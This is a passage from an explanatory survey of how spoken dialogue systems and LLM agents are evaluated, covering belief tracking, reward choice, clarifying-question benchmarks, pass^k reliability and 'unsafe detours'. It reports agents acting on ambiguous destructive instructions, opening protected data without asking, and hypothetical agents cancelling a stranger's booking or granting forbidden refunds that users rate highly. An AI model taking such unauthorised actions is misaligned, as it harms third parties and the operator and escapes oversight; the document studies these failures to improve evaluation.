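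Real systems could not calculate all this exactly. Young and colleagues say that even a moderately sized system can easily have more than 10¹⁰ possible states. Williams (2010), in *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, reports that the approach was first shown to be useful on "toy" systems. To handle larger systems, designers tracked only the most likely goals or each slot separately, and chose actions using a summary, typically of 5 to 25 features. Common learning methods still needed about 100,000 conversations, usually with simulated users.

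### Rising error rates and real callers

In a simulated test that Young and colleagues reproduce, three dialogue managers gave tourist information about an invented town. The first was a conventional manager that used only the most likely interpretation of each utterance. The other two tracked beliefs, one with a hand-written dialogue strategy and the other with a learned one. Each conversation lost one point per turn and earned 20 points if it succeeded. The researchers raised the share of wrongly understood items from zero to about half, with 5,000 conversations at each level.

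At low error rates, all three did equally well. As errors increased, the two that tracked beliefs outperformed the third, and the one with the learned strategy did best. This is a good design because it separates the benefit of tracking from the benefit of learning and shows when each matters. Testing only with clear speech would have found no difference.

The best-known result with human users is from Pittsburgh. In *Bayesian dialogue system for the Let´s Go Spoken Dialogue Challenge*, Thomson, Yu and colleagues (2010) report that Cambridge University's system had a success rate 24.5% higher than the original Let's Go system in the controlled tests. The 24.5% is a difference in percentage points, since it exactly matches the gap between systems 3 and 1 in those tests.

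With real callers, the same gap was only 4.3 points, which may be due to chance. System 4, the other POMDP system, beat system 1 by 11.6 points. Young and colleagues point out that both POMDP systems coped better with high error rates than system 1 did, despite much shorter development. This fits the simulated results. But the three systems also differed in their prompts, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the gain came from tracking beliefs.

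### Scoring the belief itself

Researchers could also test the belief separately from the rest of the system. *Dialog state tracking challenge handbook* (Williams, Raux and colleagues) describes a contest that did this with recorded calls from the public to Pittsburgh bus systems. In one example, a caller asks for East Pittsburgh. The recogniser gives "Pittsburgh" a score of .25 and "East Pittsburgh" .20. The system asks whether Pittsburgh is right, and the caller says no. A good tracker should then move its belief towards East Pittsburgh.

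After every turn, each entrant's tracker had to score the values heard so far for nine slots, such as the route and the departure stop. The scores for a slot could add up to at most 1, and the remainder was the probability that the right value hadn't come up yet. The four test sets held 3,236 calls. One set came from a system that was missing from the training data, to test whether trackers would work on a new system.

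The organisers measured accuracy, the share of turns in which the top-scoring value was right. They also wanted to measure calibration, which means that values with a score of .8 should be right 80% of the time. Calibration matters because the system uses these scores to choose its actions. In the train example, if a tracker gives Torino .95 when it should give .6, the system calculates that booking immediately is worth 8.5, when it is really worth −2, and so books without asking.

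For calibration, the handbook uses the distance between the tracker's scores and a perfect answer, which has 1 for the right value and 0 for the rest. It calls this a Brier score, but the usual Brier score is the square of that distance, and the difference is important. Suppose Torino really is right 60% of the time:

| Tracker's score for Torino | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
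| .6 (honest) | .68 | .48 |
| 1 (overconfident) | .57 | .80 |

Lower scores are better, so the unsquared distance favors the overconfident tracker, and only the squared distance favors the one that reports its uncertainty accurately. The handbook's sample output matches the unsquared distance.

Measured accuracy also depends on which turns are scored. In the same sample output, a simple baseline tracker gets the travel date right in 91.3% of all turns, but in only 82.0% of the turns where the date came up. Presumably nobody had mentioned a date yet in most of the other turns, so "not heard yet" was an easy right answer.

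Like other tests on recorded conversations, the contest couldn't show whether a better belief would have led to better calls. The organisers acknowledged that putting the tracker into a working system would be the most robust test.

### Who sets the rewards?

Designers had to choose the values 10, −20 and 1 in the train example. In 2006 Tim Paek, a researcher at Microsoft, criticised the practice of setting rewards by hand, because the rewards determine what the system learns.

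The common reward of 20 for success minus one per turn shows how much can depend on it. Imagine two strategies:

| | Success rate | Average turns | Reward if success earns 20 | Reward if success earns 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Quick | 70% | 5 | 9 | 23 |

With 20 points for success instead of 40, the system learns to be quick rather than careful and fails 50% more callers. The mathematics finds the best strategy for either number but doesn't determine which number is right. This reward also scores a wrong answer the same as no answer, which would be a serious mistake for an agent that makes bookings.

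One reply is that the designer of a hand-written strategy makes the same trade-off without writing it down. Young and colleagues consider explicit rewards a strength because they give designers an objective way to specify what they want. That seems right, but designers can still choose bad values for those rewards.

Another reply is to estimate the rewards from users' ratings, as Walker and colleagues did when they used PARADISE to train ELVIS, their telephone email reader. Young and colleagues thought this approach deserved more work but were pessimistic about getting reliable ratings. When asked whether the system gave them everything they wanted, many people say yes to be polite, or no because they expected too much. The PARADISE weights also changed from one evaluation to the next.

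A simpler safeguard is to try several plausible rewards and see what changes. In the train example, asking at least once beats booking immediately for every penalty in the table, so we can conclude that the system should ask without settling the exact penalty. How many times it should ask depends on the penalty and needs a proper argument.

### Testing questions instead of beliefs

Most of these methods don't fit an LLM agent, because nobody can list all the goals a user might have and the agent has no table of probabilities to score. An evaluator could ask the model how sure it is, but the answer might have little to do with what the agent does next.

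The agent's questions are easier to test. An evaluator can remove details from a request step by step, just as the older researchers gradually raised the recogniser's error rate. The agent can go wrong by asking a question when the request is clear or by guessing when it is not.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, did this with 500 real software problems. GPT-4o wrote a vaguer version of each. The agent received either the full or the vague version, along with one of three prompts. The neutral prompt told it that it could ask questions if anything was unclear, and the strongest one said that asking was critical to success. These are the rates of needless questions on full versions and missed questions on vague ones:

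| Model | Needless, neutral prompt | Missed, neutral prompt | Needless, strong prompt | Missed, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8% | 44% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | 81% | 36% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0% | 97% | 6% | 66% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 30% | 31% | 4% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46% | 57% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Qwen never asked a clarifying question. With the strong prompt, Llama asked one nearly every time, even when the request was clear. A test with only vague requests would have rated Llama the best of the six, so the test must also include clear ones.

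With the strong prompt, Sonnet 4 was right about whether to ask in 89% of cases and Sonnet 3.5 in 76%. But accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, and the POMDP shows why this is a mistake. Sonnet 3.5 misses necessary questions 8 percentage points less often than Sonnet 4 but asks needless ones 33 points more often. If half of all requests are vague, Sonnet 3.5 is the better choice once a wrong guess is more than about four times as bad as a needless question. If only one request in ten is vague, the threshold is about 37 times. In the train example, a wrong booking scores 30 points lower than a right one, and each question loses 1 point. With those scores, and if every missed question led to a mistake, Sonnet 3.5 would be better when half of requests are vague, and Sonnet 4 would be better when one in ten is.

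In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues required the agents to ask clarifying questions. Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, and Llama reached 54%. The best questioners explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 got about as much new information from roughly four questions per problem as Qwen got from roughly six. A simulated user with the full description answered the questions, so real users would probably be less helpful.

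### Which missing details matter?

An agent doesn't need to ask about every detail missing from a request. If someone leaves out the name of a file and the folder contains only one, a sensible agent opens it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore removed details from tasks and ran agents on what was left. They treated a missing detail as critical if the agents always failed without it, and as harmless if they always succeeded in the same way. Asking about a harmless omission would waste the user's time.

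They then gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user. On one set of tasks, which the researchers had chosen because strong models could do them, the share that an agent completed at least once in three tries was:

| Model | One detail missing | Same, with questions | Two details missing | Same, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
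| GPT-5.2 | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |

So questions help a lot, and they helped these models most when more information was missing. Pu and colleagues also calculate the gain per question and find that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions and the Gemini models too few. They say that an ideal agent would ask whenever the expected value of the answer outweighs the burden of interrupting someone. This is the POMDP's rule, but they measured the two separately and left combining them for future work.

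Removing a detail completely can be less harmful than making it vague. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while a missing detail may be easier to notice. An evaluator should test both vague and missing details.

The timing of a question matters too, because asking whether to cancel a ticket is no use after the agent has cancelled it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on vague office tasks, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked something in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through.

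### Drawing out preferences

Users sometimes leave out a preference because they haven't thought to mention it. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with trip planning. The simulated user starts with only the basics of the trip and reveals its preferences later and indirectly. For example, it might hint that it wants direct flights by mentioning a tightly packed schedule.

On average, models gave an answer that met all of the user's preferences only 20% of the time. When models could recommend only one option for each part of the trip, even Claude Sonnet 4, which elicited the most preferences by asking, elicited only 26% of them.

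Most of the models did little or no better than random guessing. Each part of the trip has about 19 options, and about four seem to be acceptable, so a random pick would succeed roughly one time in five. Eight of the eleven models found an acceptable option in at most 22% of cases. Some of these failures may come from running out of turns, but most of the models clearly learned very little about the user.

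When models could recommend several options, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.33 to 0.71, while the share of preferences it drew out by asking fell from 24% to 13%. It got credit for its best suggestion, but the user had to work out which one that was. This may be fine for a list of restaurants, and it saves the user some questions. It wouldn't work for a booking, where the agent has to choose one option.

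### Do agents ask more when a mistake would cost more?

In the train example, a bigger penalty led to more questions. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether agents that maintain software and servers behave this way. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 instructions, varying how clear the intended action was, how clearly the instruction named its target, and how far the damage from a mistake could spread.

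The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would have hit shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would have stayed contained (65.5%). An agent that weighed the consequences of its actions as a POMDP does would have acted less often when shared or live systems were at risk, at least when the instruction was unclear.

Unclear targets did the most harm. When the instruction named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds. When the instruction used a phrase that matched several things, such as "the old one", the share fell to 8.6%. The agents asked clarifying questions more often as the target became less clear, but still far too rarely.

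Ji and colleagues turned off the confirmation prompts that many of these products use, and they tested mostly small models, so the rates may differ in a typical deployment. They also compared only two levels of potential damage, which they conveyed through the wording of the instruction. Still, the result was similar for all five combinations of model and software.

The software around the model, often called a harness, also affected how often agents asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in its maker's harness and in 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that a ready-made tool for asking the user explains the difference. An evaluator should test the whole product, since a model's behavior in one harness may not carry over to another.

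### Gaps that nobody can see

Designers of the older systems listed the slots in advance, so the system could always detect a missing value, such as the departure city. This was a large advantage over LLM agents, which first have to work out that something is missing.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this depends on the kind of gap. The study made the goal, background information or restrictions in 48 tasks either vague or absent, for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished the task within the restrictions in 76.5% of runs.

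When the goal was absent, this fell to 12.5%. When the restrictions were absent, agents still finished 77.5% of the tasks, but they followed the intended restrictions in only 4.7% of runs and never did both in the same run.

The zero is partly a product of the design, because the scoring enforced restrictions that the agents never received. It would be unfair to blame them for every violation, but they rarely asked before opening protected data, as a careful agent might have.

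Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced each run that contained a question with the average result for the same task with complete instructions. This raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was absent, but only from 0% to 3.2% when restrictions were absent. The first figure is probably too high, since the estimate assumes that one reply would have supplied everything missing. The second is low because the agents seldom asked questions, so better answers wouldn't raise it much.

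This fits what Ji and colleagues found about targets. An agent that sees three old branches has an obvious reason to ask which one to delete, but nothing prompts it to ask about a prohibition it was never given. A company shouldn't count on the agent to ask about rules that matter.

### Training agents to ask

Researchers have begun to train agents to ask better questions, which again raises the problem of how to reward them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that models guided only by a prompt either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their training method uses two rewards. The first teaches the model when to ask, and depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The second teaches it what to ask, and measures how much the user's reply raises the log probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the right answer.

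The second reward is close to the older idea of a belief. In the train example, hearing "Torino" correctly raises the probability of the right city from .60 to .93, so the reward for the question would be log(.93/.60), or about 0.44. This reward doesn't require a list of goals, only a right answer for each training example. But it would be the same whether the agent was about to look up a timetable or buy a nonrefundable ticket.

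Other methods try to link clarifying questions to results. The agent in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) asks only when it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty and improve its tool use. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much each type of missing information affects success on software tasks and bases its training rewards on those measurements. This answers part of Paek's objection, since the rewards come partly from data, but someone still has to decide how much a user's time is worth.

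### A small test for an airline agent

An airline could test its agent by varying both how ambiguous a request is and how serious a mistake would be. Suppose Mia Li refers to "my San Francisco flight", and she has either one such booking or two. She wants the agent either to email her the receipt or to cancel the flight, which is nonrefundable.

| | One matching booking | Two matching bookings |
|---|---|---|
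| Email the receipt | Send it; any question is needless | Send both or ask which; either is fine |
| Cancel with no refund | Get the yes that the rules require, then cancel | Ask which one before doing anything |

The evaluator should run each version many times and count questions and wrong guesses separately for each cell. A confirmation that the company's rules require shouldn't count as a needless question. Adding a version with two bookings in which one flight has already left would also help, because a good agent would look that up instead of asking. If the agent asks which booking the user means just as often for the receipt as for the cancellation, it is responding to the ambiguity but not to how serious a mistake would be.

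## Success on repeated tries

Given the same customer message, an agent may ask which flight to cancel one day and guess the next. An agent is reliable if it succeeds every time someone makes the same request. A high average success rate doesn't guarantee this, since an agent can do well overall and still fail a particular request half the time.

Reliability also differs from robustness, which is whether an agent still succeeds when conditions change, such as when a request is reworded or a tool fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency and robustness separately. An agent that handles "cancel my subscription" correctly every time but "end my plan" wrongly every time would be consistent but not robust.

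### pass^k and pass@k

Yao and colleagues measure success on τ-bench with pass^k, the chance that all k independent runs of a scenario succeed, averaged over scenarios. An older measure from code generation, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the k runs succeeds. When k is 1, both equal the average success rate.

To estimate them, an evaluator runs each scenario n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c:

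pass^k = average over scenarios of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

pass@k = 1 − average over scenarios of C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)

C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the first formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. Suppose an agent succeeds in four of five runs and k is 4. There are five ways to choose four runs, and only one leaves out the failure, so the estimate for that scenario is 1/5, or .20. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power gives .41 here, and this method overestimates on average. When the observed rate is above the true rate, the fourth power increases by more than it decreases when the observed rate is below the true rate by the same amount.

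Another shortcut is to raise the average success rate across all tasks to the kth power. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives the rule pass^k = (pass^1)^k for a single task with independent runs, but the rule doesn't generally hold for averages over tasks. For example, a hypothetical erratic agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, while a predictable one always succeeds on 80% of tasks and never on the rest. Both average 80% on a single try, but the rule gives the correct average pass^k only for the erratic agent.

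| Agent | Average success | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic | .80 | .8⁴ ≈ .41 | 1 − .2⁴ ≈ .998 |
| Predictable | .80 | .80 | .80 |

A customer who contacts the airline once, with a typical request, has an 80% chance of success with either agent, so the average success rate is all they need to know. Someone who books the same trip every Monday is better off with the predictable agent, because the booking either works every week or fails the first time, in which case the customer learns to phone instead. With the erratic agent, the chance of four successful bookings in a row is only 41%. But when the erratic agent fails, the customer can try again and will probably succeed, as long as they noticed the failure and the first attempt did no damage.

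The predictable agent is easier for a developer to repair. It fails on the same tasks every time, so the developer can reproduce the failures, look for a missing rule, or send those requests to staff. The erratic agent's high pass@4 shows that it can do every task, though not dependably. That may be good enough for writing software, where tests can identify an attempt that works, but not for canceling airline tickets, where the airline can't make several attempts and keep the best one.

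### From τ-bench to its successors

In the original τ-bench results from 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in 61.2% of its runs on the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.612⁸, or about 2%. So GPT-4o fell between the two invented agents, dependable on some tasks and erratic on many others. It is easy to confuse pass^8 with pass@8. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) quotes the 25% as GPT-4o's pass@8, which is impossible because pass@8 can't be lower than the average success rate.

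Later results with both an average and a repeated-run score include these:

| Test | Model | Average success | All runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Bench, banking | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (four runs) |
| τ³-Bench, banking | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (four runs) |
| CAR-bench | GPT-5.2 | 68% | 53% (three runs) |
| CAR-bench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 58% (three runs) |

The banking figures come from Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*. Dividing the last column by the average gives the chance that, once a run has succeeded, the next three runs of that task will too. That chance rose from 36% for GPT-5.2 to 55% for GPT-5.5, so the newer model can do more tasks and is also more consistent on the ones it can do.

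The best average and the best pass^4 can belong to different agents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with several ways of searching the bank's documents. GPT-5.2 had the highest average, but another agent had the highest pass^4, at 13.4%, or 13 of the 97 tasks compared with GPT-5.2's nine. On CAR-bench's *Dev Set Leaderboard*, for in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 also has the highest average but comes third when all three runs must succeed. All these gaps are small, so the order could change with more tasks.

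At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* listed Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%, which is effectively a tie. These newer scores are higher than GPT-5.5's 37.4% but aren't comparable with it, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to corrected tasks and an improved grader in August. They also come without pass^k. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, a different benchmark, Artificial Analysis runs every task three times but reports only the average, though it could calculate pass^3 from the same runs.

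LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9% on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. If runs are independent, an average of 99.3% guarantees a pass^4 of at least .993⁴, or about 97%. But Claude's pass^100 could be anywhere from about 50%, if its failures are spread evenly across tasks, to 99%, if they all come from tasks it always fails.

### Studies of the same task run five times

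Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times per task on 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known faults and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to zero. Runs can still differ at that setting because the order in which a server adds up numbers can depend on how busy it is, and the resulting rounding differences sometimes change a word. For reasoning models, they had to keep the makers' default settings, so ordinary sampling may also explain some of the variation in those models' results.

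They scored the consistency of each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Researchers can use it to study whether more capable models are also more consistent, but a customer would find it misleading, because an agent that fails every time scores 1. With only five runs, an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run scores .20 on average, rather than 0.

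Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Restricting the test to the sound airline tasks raised every model's accuracy but didn't reliably raise consistency, so ambiguous instructions are probably not the main cause of the variation. In separate robustness tests, most models handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request.

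*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) shows how much a single run can mislead. In five repeats of 87 tasks, a Claude Sonnet model passed 19.3% of runs. It passed 24 tasks at least once (a pass@5 of about 28%) but only 12 all five times (a pass^5 of about 14%). The variance in scores was .143 between tasks and .040 between repeats of the same task, so about 22% of the variance in single-run scores depended on which run the benchmark recorded. Tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower on the reruns, and those with a recorded failure higher. Reporting an agent's best run will therefore overstate its performance on the next one.

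Variation also depends on the agent. On 50 tasks under identical conditions, results changed between runs on 18% of tasks for GPT-Sol and 46% for Sonnet. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests analytical work in several stages, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3 on tasks where the right decision was to stop, so it must have got each of those tasks right either every time or never, like the predictable agent.

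*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent solves always, sometimes and never. Developers should look for unsteady decisions in the middle group. The paper also uses a paired statistical test to compare the number of successes on each task before and after a change to the setup. This detects progress that pass^k misses. For example, if a task goes from one success in three tries to two in three, its estimated pass^3 is still zero.

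### Why older evaluations seldom measured this

Most of the variation in flow-chart systems came from callers and speech recognition, so early evaluators varied those and had less reason to repeat the same request.

With a few hundred calls, evaluators could also calculate a standard error for the success rate, but this measures only how precisely the test estimated the average. It shrinks as calls accumulate, even if the system fails the same caller every other day.

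The 2001 Communicator evaluation came fairly close to testing repeated use, because frequent travellers kept to one system for six months. But they called about different trips, so a failed call might mean that the trip was harder. Researchers could easily have had older simulated users repeat one goal a thousand times, but they usually reported the average reward over all conversations. Yao and colleagues saw a language model's varied wording as an advantage, because it lets an evaluator rerun one scenario as a slightly different conversation each time.

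### Separating the agent's variation from the user's

In the original τ-bench experiments, the agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated user at temperature 1, so much of the difference between runs may have come from the simulated user. A low pass^k could mean that the agent makes different decisions in the same situation, or that it handles only some ways of asking.

Yao and colleagues examined failed airline runs and blamed the simulated user for at most 4% of them. But a simulated user can also cause variation between runs without making a mistake. The simulated Mia Li might mention her booking number first in one run and her destination first in another. Both openings are reasonable, but the agent may handle only one.

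An evaluator can separate the two by crossing several users with several repeats. For each scenario, the evaluator prepares, say, four versions of the customer, each with a fixed opening message and fixed rules about what to reveal. The versions should run on different models, since the choice of model can shift an agent's score. Shi and colleagues already use such rules at important moments. One of their customers asks for express delivery if the agent asks about shipping, and a language model improvises the rest. The evaluator then runs every version five times. Here are invented results for two agents:

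| | Customer 1 | Customer 2 | Customer 3 | Customer 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent P | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% |
| Agent Q | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% |

If p is the success rate with one customer and n is the number of repeats, the two sources of variation are:

variation between repeats = average of p(1 − p) · n/(n − 1)

variation between customers = variance of the four success rates − (variation between repeats)/n

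The subtraction corrects for the small differences that chance would produce among the four rates even if the customers made no difference. For agent P, the variation between repeats is .05 and the variation between customers is .16 − .01 = .15, so three-quarters of the total comes from the customers. For agent Q, the variation between repeats is .20, and the variation between customers comes out slightly below zero, which counts as zero.

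Agent P needs to get better at handling whatever customer 4 does differently, and agent Q needs to make more consistent decisions. The average alone would hide that agent P serves three kinds of customer perfectly and nearly always fails the fourth. Four customers in one scenario give only a rough estimate, so the evaluator should average the results over many scenarios. Fifty scenarios, with four customers each and five repeats per customer, make 1,000 runs. These would cost about $610 at the 2024 rate of 61 cents per run for GPT-4o and its simulated user on the shop tasks.

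Some of the variation between repeats still comes from the user, because the language model improvises part of the customer's side. A stricter check is to freeze a conversation just before an important decision and ask the agent for its next action 20 times. Any difference must then come from the agent or the software it runs on, though the check covers only that moment. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) similarly tests whether a prompt's wording matters by comparing how much scores change when the prompt is reworded with how much they change when the same test is rerun.

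### How many clean runs are enough?

A perfect record over a few runs is weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time on a task will pass five runs in a row about a third of the time, so Sonnet may not be reliable on some of the 12 tasks it passed every time.

If an agent fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to .05 gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

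p = 1 − .05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Clean runs, no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that completes 300 runs without a failure has an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate, which still allows for 1,000 failures among 100,000 customers. With one failure in the 300 runs, the bound rises to about 1.6%. If the developer then fixes the fault, the count has to start again because the earlier runs tested a different agent.

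The 300 runs also have to be independent and resemble the requests the agent will get. Running one scenario 300 times bounds the failure rate for that scenario only. Running 100 scenarios three times each is better, but if the agent fails some scenarios every time, the second and third runs don't help find them. The evaluator then effectively has 100 observations, and the bound is about 3%. Running 300 different scenarios once each brings the bound back to 1% for the whole range of requests, but gives no estimate of pass^k. An airline that wants both the bound and pass^k needs two sets of runs, one that repeats a modest number of scenarios many times and one that covers as many different scenarios as possible.

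## Unsafe detours: harm on the way to a completed task

An unsafe detour is a harmful or unauthorised action that an agent takes on the way to a result, whether or not the result is correct. Three hundred successful runs in a row don't rule out detours if success only means a correct final result.

Suppose that Mia Li wants to fly to San Francisco and the flight she asks for is full. An agent could go wrong in several ways:

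| What the agent does | What kind of fault it is |
|---|---|
| Asks for her booking number three times, then books her on a later flight that day | Inefficient path |
| Misreads a date and offers a flight on the wrong day, which she accepts | Honest mistake |
| Cancels her ex-husband's ticket because she asked it to | Harmful request, carried out |
| Cancels a stranger's reservation to free a seat for her | Unsafe detour |

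A user who makes a harmful request wants the harm, so the test is whether the agent refuses. In an unsafe detour, the request itself is harmless. Mia Li only wanted a seat, and she may never find out how the agent got it for her.

It's harder to separate a detour from an honest mistake. One workable test is to ask whether the action would have been allowed if everything the agent believed were true. Offering that flight would have been fine if the date had been what the agent thought it was, but cancelling a stranger's reservation would still have been wrong. The test gives an awkward answer when the agent had no good reason for its belief. An agent that assumes a ticket is less than 24 hours old without checking passes this test, but if the rules depend on the ticket's age, skipping the check seems closer to a detour than to a mistake.

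### Older path measures counted annoyance

Evaluators of telephone systems also looked at the path to a completed task. Danieli and Gerbino counted inappropriate replies and repairs, and others counted the turns spent on corrections. Walker and colleagues' definition of a cost was broad enough to include an unsafe detour, but in practice evaluators counted things like time, turns and repairs. The shorter of the two Torino calls contained one repair utterance and the longer contained ten, which might take up a minute of the caller's time and try their patience.

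This was reasonable, given what those systems could do. A timetable system could mislead a caller, who might then miss a train and a job interview, but it could not alter another passenger's booking. The harm fell on the caller, and PARADISE already counted it as a loss of task success.

A sum also suited costs of this kind. Walker and colleagues used one because success and the costs seemed independent, so that a caller would mind an extra repair about equally in a good call and a bad one. In a sum, a large enough benefit can make up for any drawback. Most callers would accept a few repairs in exchange for the right train, but the stranger who loses a seat to Mia Li gets nothing in return.

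### Why users' ratings give harm the wrong weight

An evaluator could add detours to the PARADISE function as one more cost and let the regression find the weight. The trouble with this is that:

1. The regression takes its weights from users' ratings.
2. Users rate what they notice.
3. Some harm is invisible to the user, some falls on other people, and some pleases the user.
4. So the weight for these kinds of harm will be close to zero, or will count the harm as a benefit.

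The first premise is true by design. An evaluator could set the weight by hand instead, but then the ratings no longer justify it.

The second has exceptions, because people sometimes discover harm later. A survey sent a month after the flight would reveal a missing booking, and a form showing the final record would reveal it sooner. But Mia Li wouldn't learn from either what happened to the stranger. The simulated user in τ-bench can't see the agent's tool calls, and most real customers can't either.

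Examples are enough to establish the third premise. An agent might open another customer's profile to copy an address, which nobody on the call would see. It might take that customer's seat for the caller. Or it might grant a refund that the rules forbid, which would please the caller at the airline's expense.

So the conclusion seems right for these kinds of harm, though not for obvious harm to the user. Rare detours would cause a statistical problem even if users noticed all of them. If 1% of 560 runs contain a detour, the regression has to estimate its weight from only five or six ratings.

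To see how much this can matter, take two invented agents. Agent X completes 95% of its tasks but breaks a rule in 5% of its runs, all of them among the successes. Agent Y completes 88% and never breaks a rule. Suppose that raters give an ordinary success 6 out of 7 and a failure 3. The averages then depend on how they rate a success that involved a broken rule:

| Who rates the rule-breaking runs | Rating for those runs | Agent X's average | Agent Y's average |
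|---|---|---|---|
| Users who notice nothing | 6 | 5.85 | 5.64 |
| Users who enjoy an unauthorised refund | 7 | 5.90 | 5.64 |
| Reviewers who know what happened | 1 | 5.60 | 5.64 |

In the second row, agent X scores higher than it would have if it had kept to the rules.

### Could informed reviewers rate the runs instead?

The natural reply to the whole argument, given in the last row, is that the evaluator could replace users with reviewers who see the tool log, know the company's rules and understand who was affected. This deals with the second premise and most of the third, and it puts agent Y ahead.

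But agent Y wins by only 0.04 points. If it had completed 86% of its tasks instead of 88%, it would have scored 5.58 and lost. The margin is this small partly because reviewers can't score below 1, whether the agent forgot to ask for a confirmation or published every passenger's passport number. In the average, losing five points for the passports counts the same as losing one point on each of five slow conversations. A longer scale would help, but reviewers would have to decide how many slow conversations are as bad as one leaked passport number, and they would probably disagree widely.

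Reviewers are more useful for the yes-or-no question of whether a run broke a rule. Even that isn't easy to automate, since the judge in Im's study was lenient.

### Ranking the two agents

Once someone has marked the rule-breaking runs, the evaluator still has to combine them with the completion rate. A weighted sum subtracts w points for each percentage point of runs with a violation:

score = completion rate − w × violation rate

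Agent X gets 95 − 5w and agent Y gets 88, so agent X wins whenever w is below 1.4. Counting every rule-breaking run as a failure is the same as setting w to 1 here, because all of agent X's violations are in runs that completed the task. A cap instead excludes any agent whose violation rate is above a limit and ranks the rest by completion rate.

| Method | Agent X | Agent Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
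| Weighted sum, w = 0.5 | 92.5 | 88 | X |
| Rule-breaking runs count as failures | 90 | 88 | X |
| Weighted sum, w = 10 | 45 | 88 | Y |
| Cap of 1% on violations | Excluded | 88 | Y |

The second method still doesn't put agent Y first. It gives agent X no credit for a run with a violation, but it subtracts nothing further, so an agent that takes a stranger's seat scores zero, the same as one that apologises and gives up.

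A large enough w fixes this comparison but not every other one. With w at 10, agent X would still outscore a scrupulous agent that completed 40% of its tasks. Only a cap below 5% excludes agent X whichever agents it is compared with.

The case against a cap is that agent Y also lets people down. Out of 1,000 customers, agent X leaves 50 without a result and breaks a rule for another 50, while agent Y leaves 120 without a result. Avoiding the 50 violations may not justify disappointing 70 more customers if each violation is a voucher worth €20 too much. The airline pays for those vouchers itself and can work out the cost, so a weighted sum in euros is probably the right tool. A cap makes more sense if the violations are cancellations of other people's flights, because the 70 customers can be passed to staff, while the 50 strangers may not find out until they reach the airport.

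This suggests separate limits for different kinds of violation, perhaps 2% for skipping a minor confirmation and a far lower limit for accessing or changing another customer's records. Someone has to choose the limits, just as someone has to choose the weights, but limits are easier to debate because a manager or regulator can understand "at most one customer in 1,000" but not "w = 1.4".

A cap has two practical drawbacks. An agent that does nothing will pass it, so the evaluator also needs a minimum completion rate on tasks that require a change. It also takes many clean runs to show that an agent stays under a low cap.

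### What a check of the final records misses

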